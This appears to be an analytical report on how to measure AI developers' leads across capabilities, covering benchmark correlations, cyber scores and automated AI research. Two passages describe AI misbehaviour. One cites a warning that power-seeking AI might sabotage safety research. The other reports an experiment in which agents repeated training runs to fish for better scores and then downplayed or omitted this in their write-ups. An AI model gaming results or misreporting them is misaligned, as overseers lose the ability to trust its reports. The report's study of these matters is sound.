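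If the same models are best at both safety and capabilities research, there is little reason to measure the two separately. Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that the abilities needed to run alignment experiments "very heavily overlap" with those needed for capabilities research. Both require an agent to write code, train models and interpret the results. OpenAI wants to build a single automated researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

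The interpretability results also suggest a large overlap. Tan and colleagues compared the agents' ranking with a general index from Artificial Analysis and found a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. In one exception, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 effectively tied, with overall scores of 65.8 and 65.4, although Moonshot was more than four months behind Anthropic on Epoch's general index. But the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, which gave Anthropic its lead on that index.

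The overlap is probably smaller in what Cotton-Barratt calls conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it. In the August experiment, people chose the ten failures and the tests, and the agents improved the scores. Fortune (2026) also reports that high-level research planning is a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers hand to AI. A developer could be far ahead in running experiments but no better than its rivals at deciding which experiments would show that a model is safe.

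A separate measure of safety ability would be most useful if it covered conceptual work, but conceptual work is also the hardest to score. Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research, though someone would first have to decide what good answers look like.

A model can also be less trustworthy at safety research than at capabilities research. Carlsmith warns that AI systems seeking power might sabotage safety research while doing capabilities research properly, because successful safety work would get in their way. Two developers with equally skilled models could then get very different amounts of usable safety work from them.

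### Renting a rival's model

A developer can use a model it didn't build for safety research. If its own models are six months behind, it can pay for access to the leader's newest released model and immediately get almost the same help as the leader gets. Tan and colleagues, who work at a Chinese research institute and university, used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others to study a Google model. Wen and colleagues published the code and datasets from their April experiment, so other developers can build on it.

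Safeguards can make a rented model less useful, however. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to improve the safety of a Gemma 4 model that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. They left out questions about biology and medicine to avoid triggering safeguards. A company would need those questions to protect its own model against requests for biological weapons. To use a rented model, it might also have to show a competitor confidential code or data.

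A rival can't rent a model that the leader hasn't released, so a lead in safety work matters most while the leader keeps its best model private. Anthropic's 14-day wait can create a short period when this is true. If the company held a model back for six months, its safety researchers would have the model's help during that time, and outsiders couldn't buy access to it.

Renting a model also doesn't give a customer access to its internals. A trailing developer can use a rented model to examine or retrain its own systems, but not the leader's model. Claude Sonnet 5 could help align an early version of Opus 4.8 only because Anthropic controlled both. If dangerous behaviour appears first in the strongest models, only the leader and anyone it gives access will be able to study that behaviour in the models' internals.

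It is less clear how much looking inside a model helps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, current tools for reading a model's internals don't clearly improve the performance of AI agents that investigate models. These agents can also work from a model's behaviour alone, which any paying customer can observe. Being able to retrain the model is a more definite advantage, because the August experiment depended on it.

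A leader also has less to fear from a rival that catches up in safety work than from one that catches up in hacking. The developer with a three-month lead in the earlier example could still use its models to triple the speed of its safety research if its rival did the same. How long it can work depends on its lead in other capabilities, and how much it achieves in that time depends on how good its own models are at safety work, whether or not they are better than a rival's. The overlap in skills limits how freely the leader can share its models, though, because a rival that rents one for safety research may also learn from it how to build more capable systems.

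## Do AI capabilities rise together?

If a developer were six months ahead in everything, all four positions would give the same figure, and a general score would be enough. They give different figures only if a developer can be far ahead in one capability and level with its rivals in another. Researchers have looked for such uneven leads mainly by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest.

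### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs. For each pair, it calculated a *rank correlation* across the models that had scores on both. The correlation is 1 if the two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The median was 0.73 across all pairs. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

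These figures are rough because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. The general index had a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but the lowest correlation was 0.46, so the models rank quite differently on at least one of them.

Other researchers have used *factor analysis*, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early studies. One found three factors in the scores of 29 models, and the other found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. In newer data, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

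A large general factor can coexist with abilities that are barely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a general factor that accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, which was not among the five.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones are real. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors for 60 models because it used a looser rule. Zhu's stricter rule gave one factor for a different set of models.

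### What is left after general ability

Suppose each model's coding score is plotted against its mathematics score. If models that score well on coding usually score well on mathematics too, the points form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. A model's position along the cloud shows how good it is overall. Its distance to either side of the cloud's centre line shows how much better it is at coding or at mathematics than its overall level would suggest.

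*Principal component analysis* finds such directions when there are dozens of tests instead of two. The first component is the direction in which the models differ most. The second is the direction in which they differ most among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the general index. The first component accounts for about half the variance among the models. Its main benchmarks all have positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model therefore scores high on this component by doing well on nearly all of them.

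Epoch ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape to see how large a component could become by chance. The second component was on the borderline of what chance would produce, and the remaining ones looked like noise. The second component gives positive weight to tests in which models work as agents, for example by operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

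Most models had taken only some of the tests, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. This may make the data look more consistent than they are.

A larger dataset has a similar structure. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors predicted missing scores better than one or three did. The first factor was general ability. Four of the five models at one end of the second factor were Claude models, and the five at the other end included GPT-5.4.

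But the second factors in the two analyses differ somewhat. In Epoch's analysis, Claude models stand out for agentic work. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, Claude models are at the end associated with coding and long documents, while agentic web search is at the opposite end, with competition mathematics. Both analyses suggest that different developers' models have different strengths, but neither reliably identifies those strengths.

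Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict the rest of a model's benchmark scores from five of them, with a median error of about 4 points. That is accurate enough to tell a customer roughly how good a model is, but it is less useful for measuring a lead, because two leading models can differ by only 4 points.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out, and this alone produces high correlations. A lead usually compares models released only months apart. The following invented scores show how much this matters:

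| Model | Release | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | July 2023 | 10 | 5 |
| B | March 2024 | 22 | 15 |
| C | December 2024 | 35 | 30 |
| D | July 2025 | 50 | 48 |
| E | May 2026 | 70 | 72 |
| F | June 2026 | 72 | 76 |
| G | June 2026 | 74 | 70 |
| H | July 2026 | 76 | 74 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. To get S, one takes the difference between each model's two ranks, squares it and adds up the results. Models A to D have the same rank on both tests, so they add nothing. The ranks of E and H differ by one place and those of F and G by two, so S = 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. For all eight models, the correlation is 1 − 60/504, or 0.88. For the four models from 2026, it is 1 − 60/60, which is 0.

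Suppose the scores on both tests rise by 2 points a month. The developer of G is then one month behind the leader in coding but three months behind in mathematics. The developer of F leads in mathematics by one month but is two months behind in coding. The correlation of 0.88 is higher than Epoch's median, but it does not show these differences.

The real data have a similar range. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. The four highest-scoring models released between April and July 2026 are within 1.5 points of one another. Benchmarks can all reflect the 36-point gain since GPT-4 and still put different models first among those four.

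A low correlation between different capabilities among the top models wouldn't prove that those capabilities are unrelated. If the models' true abilities are almost equal, random errors in the scores largely determine their order and can hide a real connection.

Zhu tested how much of the general factor reflects release dates, using 96 model versions with scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks. Release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted, the general factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

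The drop of 14.9 percentage points is uncertain because the sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Even after the adjustment, Zhu's rule found only one factor, so dates do not fully explain why abilities seem to rise together. But the 96 versions included the same model at different levels of effort, and a model that thinks for longer tends to do better on many tests at once. Part of the remaining agreement may come from these differences in effort, which have little to do with one developer's lead over another.

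Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on tests of paid professional work from its other scores. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. The three-factor summary predicted better with the statistical methods that fitted the data best, but the simple average predicted better with others. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them. Zhu recommends comparing models released in the same period, which is also the comparison a developer needs to measure its lead.

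### Domain scores

Epoch's domain scores show differences between current models more directly. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only the tests in one domain. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. At 14 points a year, it is about four months further along in mathematics than overall.

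Epoch scales the domain scores so that each rises at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can therefore show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics, but not that AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported in May that most generations of Claude had done better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores suggested, but that the mathematics gap was narrowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general scores in mathematics, a difference of less than a month of progress. In June, Claude Fable 5 took first place on a new version of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Weakness at very hard mathematics had helped define "Claudiness", so this result shows that a developer's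 profile can change within a few generations of models.

A domain can itself contain several abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about two months earlier, on three coding tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 56% | 37% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% |
| DeepSWE | 68% | 72% |

Although all three tests measure coding and both models come from the same company, the newer model was far ahead on one test and slightly behind on another.

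### The cyber score

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 and fitted a new version.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compared models with the trend in cyber scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These estimates put Anthropic roughly three and a half months ahead of OpenAI in cyber after allowing for the 16 days between the two releases, though the intervals overlap.

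This suggests that Anthropic's advantage lasted longer than the few weeks between the two releases. Some people had thought the models were equal because early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish the finished version from GPT-5.5.

Epoch distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and building an *exploit*, an attack that uses the flaw. An attacker needs both skills. The cyber score mostly measures building exploits, and Epoch considers Mythos Preview much better at this than GPT-5.5. Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws, because no public test of that skill is still hard enough for the best models.

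Evidence from real software is ambiguous. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free model use, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's lead in cyber may therefore have been several months for building exploits and much shorter for finding flaws.

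### A version of the index with four scores

An extension of Epoch's index gives each model four ability scores instead of one. They cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D)))

where the A's are the model's abilities, the w's are the benchmark's weights, D is its difficulty and g is the score from pure guessing. On a test with four answer options, g is 0.25. A model whose weighted abilities just equal the difficulty gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%.

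The extension also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and a single score fits them badly. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy but can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models have the opposite profile. The version with four scores predicted held-out results much better than a version with one.

The four abilities are less certain than this success suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities without further assumptions. The builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill, and that a new model is usually better than its predecessor. No current frontier model had been scored on the tests that mainly define the question-answering ability, so that ability's score is of little use for comparing those models. The data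 also include people, so the need for four abilities partly reflects differences between people and models rather than differences among models.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which may be wrong for some dangers. For example, AISI's 32-step network attack takes both hacking skill and long-term planning, and a model that lacked one could not finish it, however good it was at the other. The builders tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities, but the calculation did not converge.

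### One deep ability or many separate ones

There are two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and a developer has to do different work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the improvements at once.

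AI capabilities have sometimes risen together and sometimes separately. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, which learned to predict text from the web, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The reason capabilities rise together determines how a rival can catch up. If the deep explanation is right, a rival can't become much better at hacking without becoming better at everything, so a rise in its general score would be a warning. If the contingent explanation is right, the rival can collect training data on hacking and catch up there while its general score barely moves. A rival with less money would then have to choose which domains to keep up in, so the leader's advantage could vary widely between them.

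Epoch treats Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one kind of training improved everything. But training on specialised data might carry over well to other tasks, so the spending isn't conclusive.

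*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits better with the view that capabilities rise together because developers train for all of them. The researchers selected training data for each of ten benchmarks separately. Each dataset produced the best score, or tied for the best, on its target benchmark. Data chosen for one language test improved another language test but lowered scores on tests of knowledge. Data chosen for all ten benchmarks together avoided these losses and did well on every benchmark. A developer that trains for many abilities at once could therefore produce a model that seems to have one general ability.

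Experiments that give all models the same preparation suggest that AI capabilities do rise together. Zhang (2026) reports that 24 benchmarks often ranked 61 models differently. Assuming no ties, the average agreement implies that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained every model on material for each benchmark before testing it, the rankings became much more consistent, and a single factor explained almost all the variation in scores.

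Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar in mathematics. Models specially trained in mathematical reasoning had outscored the models they were built from by an average of 27 percentage points. Most of that gap disappeared when Wang and Heckel let all the models practise on the test questions, with the correct answer to only one example problem. Some of the specialised models had apparently learned more about handling that kind of test than about reasoning. Models trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 kept an advantage, so some training produces a lasting difference. The models tested had at most about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, so the result may not hold at the frontier.

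Epoch proposes a more direct test, checking whether models with high general scores also do well on a benchmark that measures something unusual. If they did, without having trained for anything like it, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test.

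Both explanations may be partly right. General ability could determine how quickly a model learns a skill, while training determines which skills it has now. In that case, a developer's lead in hacking would be least secure against a rival with equal general ability, because the rival might need only a short period of specialised training to catch up. If the rival's model were open-weight, anyone with enough skill and computing power could do that training. Defenders would then have less time than the model's low cyber score at release suggested.

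## Does a lead in AI research carry over to other capabilities?

AI research produces specialised training, so a developer whose models do AI research well may be able to build a lead in whichever domain it chooses. Suppose two developers' models start out equally good at hacking and biology, but one developer's models are much better at AI research. If that developer soon pulls ahead in everything else, outsiders mainly need to watch its lead in AI research. If its other leads take years to develop, or develop only in some domains, outsiders also have to measure each domain.

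Part of a lead in AI research carries over directly to hacking, because both require a model to write code and find mistakes in it. The rest carries over only when the developer's AI systems help build a stronger successor that is better at hacking or biology. The case for ranking AI research first depends mostly on this slower route, since programming skill is of limited use in a biology laboratory.

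### The steps in between

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an idea becomes part of a model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a main model's training. A failure at any point can hold up the whole process. For a research lead to become a lead in hacking or biology, the new model also has to be better in that domain.

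| Step | What can slow it |
|---|---|
| AI agents complete research tasks | Poor judgement, and the time people need to direct and check the work |
| The developer runs more experiments | Computing power |
| The experiments lead to better training methods | A shortage of good ideas, and improvements that become harder to find |
| The developer trains a stronger model | Computing power and safety work |
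| The model improves in a particular domain | A lack of data, and slow experiments in the real world |

Speeding up one step of AI research helps only until another step limits progress. If AI agents prepared ten times as many experiments but the company had no additional chips to run them on, most of the experiments would wait.

### Leading in only part of AI research

AI research also involves several different skills. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, using a classification by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments and models, analysing results, and communicating. Agents could be excellent at building code and datasets but poor at deciding what to work on, so a developer could lead in one part of AI research and trail in another.

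*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science, shows how much such a partial lead is worth. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest continues at its old speed, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here are three invented developers:

| Developer | Share of research work that AI speeds up | Speed of that work | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 times normal | 3.6 times normal |
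| B | 80% | 100 times normal | 4.8 times normal |
| C | 90% | 10 times normal | 5.3 times normal |

Developer B's agents are ten times as fast as developer A's, but B's research is only about a third faster, because people still do a fifth of the original work at the old speed. Developer C's agents are no faster than A's, but they can do half of the work that A leaves to people, so C's research is the fastest of the three. A developer with the best coding agents could therefore trail in AI research as a whole.

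The research skills that are hardest to automate are also the hardest to test. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It arranges research skills as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally setting the direction of research. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs when they wrote the report. A developer that led on every published test of AI research might therefore have led only on the lower rungs.

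### How well agents do research tasks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A developer whose models have half the leader's time horizon is about 3.6 months behind if it keeps up the same pace.

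METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. In one, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as it does when a researcher chooses a new direction.

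In the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

The 46% figure is for October and counts only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. In March it was 23%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they gave agents, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation rather than better models.

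Small differences on single tasks can become large ones over a whole project. Suppose a project has three successive tasks, agents have a 46% chance of success on each regardless of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes. Agents would finish about 9.7% of such projects (0.46³). At March's rate of 23%, they would finish about 1.2%, an eighth as many. A developer with moderately better agents could therefore be far ahead in research that runs without people.

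In practice people do step in, which makes the difference smaller. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Long (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. In an internal survey, staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

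None of these figures measures research progress directly. More code doesn't necessarily mean better models, and people may misjudge their own productivity. METR gave little weight to a different survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's evidence is stronger for experiments that somebody has already specified, which Claude could carry out as well as or better than skilled people. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to almost 100% fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is necessary for original research, but it doesn't require a new idea.

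A later Anthropic index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. The index weights tasks by the time they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate, so the two figures don't show which company is ahead.

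### Finding better training methods

A company can complete many more research tasks without finding a better way to train models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tested this step separately, by asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for improving a model after its main training. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no access to the internet.

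Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch measured how much of the human method's gain over a strong existing method each agent achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and the human one 70, an agent that scored 53 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

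GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, while Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Sol's result would be 35% without Epoch's adjustment for its method, which made training much slower. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

The agents also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A developer that used these agents would have to check every result itself, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

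Agents had trouble both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally studied the questions rejected both results.

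These are small samples, with one training method and two research questions. In the experiment on safety research, the agents that trained a strong model under a weaker one's supervision did much better when they could score many attempts quickly. Agents inside the companies also have newer models and far more computing power than the agents in Epoch's test. The Rundown AI reports that staff whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement. If the account of GPT-6.2 Astra is accurate, AI has started to contribute at the step where it did worst in Epoch's test.

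### Training a stronger model

The best evidence that faster research produces stronger models comes from METR's autumn study of Anthropic. The company's results on clearly defined tasks improved at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and the study found that AI probably explained most of the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate would have been about 1.7 without Anthropic's newest internal models, so earlier releases alone would have shown less of the speedup.

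The study wasn't a controlled experiment, since nobody could observe the same company without AI, so other changes may explain part of the increase. It also provides little evidence on whether models improved equally at tasks without clear goals.

Computing power limits this step as well as the earlier ones. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, partly because of agents and partly because it had more computing power. The company expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes others. A developer with better AI researchers but fewer chips might then have more good ideas than it could test, while a rival with more chips tested more ideas, but weaker ones.

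Safety work can also delay the step, sometimes because of a danger in a single domain. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra because of its hacking ability, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A careful developer that gets ahead in hacking may therefore have to slow research on its strongest model, while a careless rival can continue at full speed.

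### Which domains improve first

A stronger model need not improve equally at everything. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure was a set of unusual machine-learning problems, for which Epoch had too little older data to rule out an acceleration. Developers have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without this advantage.

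By the same reasoning, cyber is probably the dangerous capability that benefits soonest from a lead in AI research. A program can check whether an attack worked, and a developer can build as many practice networks as it has the resources to run. Five days after OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in cyber, it said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The timing is consistent with automated research having improved the hacking skill, but doesn't show that it did, because both abilities also depend on programming.

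Biology has two obstacles that matter less in cyber. One is a shortage of what Toner and colleagues call "last-mile" data, the large amount of information about a particular job that a model may need to do it well. AI companies produce plenty of data about AI research by doing it, but have much less about laboratory work. How serious this shortage is depends on *sample efficiency*, meaning how well a system learns a new task from limited data. A model that learned from a few examples, as people often can, would hardly need last-mile data.

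The other obstacle is that experts in many fields can't solve a problem by thinking alone. They have to run experiments and use the result of each one to plan the next. Copies of an AI system can read thousands of papers at once, but they still have to wait for the first experiment to end before starting the second. Simulations and automated laboratories could shorten the wait, though it isn't yet clear in which fields they will work well enough.

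An invented example shows how the same lead in research can produce different leads in two domains. A round of improvement in cyber takes four months of AI research and one month of outside testing. A round in biology takes four months of AI research and eight months in the laboratory. One developer's AI halves the research time, while its rival works at the old speed:

| Domain | Faster developer's time per round | Rival's time per round | Faster developer's lead after 30 months |
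|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| Biology | 10 months | 12 months | 6 months |

After 30 months, the faster developer has completed ten rounds in cyber and its rival six. The rival needs another 20 months to complete the remaining four. In biology, the faster developer is only half a round ahead. The example assumes that the rival copies nothing and that neither developer can do research and testing at the same time. If laboratory work could run alongside AI research, both developers might finish each biology round in eight months, and the faster one would gain no lead there.

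Developers also choose which domains to improve. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than the employee could have built alone. Each environment lets a model practise a kind of task. A careless company could use the same tools to make practice tasks in hacking, or a company could leave dangerous biology out of its training as a precaution. A rival's skill at AI research therefore indicates how fast it could acquire a dangerous ability, which may be much faster than its progress so far.

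### Why experts disagree

Participants in the workshop disagreed about the early steps as well as the last one. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could develop:

- AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Its help makes research 20% more productive at first, but later 10, 100 and even 1,000 times as productive.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but the improvements it finds are too small to keep the process going, and capabilities level off.
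- AI speeds up some activities, such as programming, while people remain necessary for others and limit the overall pace.
- Research creates new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

In the first case, a research lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. In the second, rivals would eventually reach the same plateau. In the third and fourth, a developer with average models and excellent staff could keep up with one that had better models.

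New data may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain results that seem to contradict its view. In 2025, for example, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected slow progress could reply that these were the tasks easiest to describe and check, so progress would stop once such tasks ran out.

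METR's estimate for Anthropic, which came more than a year after the workshop, is evidence against the view that AI would make little difference to the pace of research, but it doesn't rule out a limit further on. By Amdahl's law, research could become almost five times as fast while people still did a fifth of the original work, so a doubling is compatible with both the first and third possibilities.

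Some participants thought it obvious that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would succeed at most other things. Others thought it would fall far short without expensive efforts to collect data and adapt it to each field. Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether sample efficiency improves as companies automate more of their research, how useful training in simulation is for real tasks, and whether automated data collection works. If the sceptics are right, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind automated research inside them, and governments could use that time to prepare.

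### Whether safety research speeds up as much

Automation may also speed up some kinds of AI research more than others. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking the extent and effects of automation. They want companies to find out whether AI is helping capabilities research more than safety research, because existing data, mainly from benchmarks, do not show this.

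The simplest ways to find out are to test AI systems on both kinds of research and to survey staff. Staff surveys have the weakness METR pointed out, so Chan and colleagues also propose randomised trials. A company would randomly assign comparable tasks to people and AI systems, or to people with and without AI, and compare the results. These trials provide better evidence but take much more work.

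Other metrics track automation through a company's resources, such as how many researchers it employs, how it divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of labour. A company that spends more and more on computing power while its research staff shrinks is probably automating quickly. But it might instead be training larger models or running short of money for salaries, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together.

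Another concern is the order in which abilities arrive. If forecasting is easier to automate than help with making biological weapons, society could get better warnings of attacks before the weapons become easier to make. If the weapons skills come first, faster research makes the danger worse.

To help show how far a research lead carries over, a company could ask its cyber and biology teams separately how much AI has sped up their work, and compare the answers with how fast its models' scores are rising in each domain. If work had sped up more and scores were rising faster in cyber than in biology, a rival with equally good AI researchers would probably catch up in hacking first.

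## How to judge a developer that leads in some domains and trails in others

When domains improve at different speeds, a developer can be near the frontier in one and far behind in another. CAISI saw this pattern when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and about as capable in cyber as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

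### Mixed profiles in CAISI's tests

CAISI reported GLM-5.2's results on nine benchmarks in four domains. Averaging them within each domain gives this comparison with Anthropic's Mythos Preview:

| Domain | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 30% | 61% | 31 |
| Software engineering | 59% | 85% | 26 |
| Science and knowledge | 83% | 88% | 5 |
| Mathematics | 97% | 97% | 0 |

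The tie in mathematics says little, because both models solved almost all of the high-school competition problems that CAISI used.

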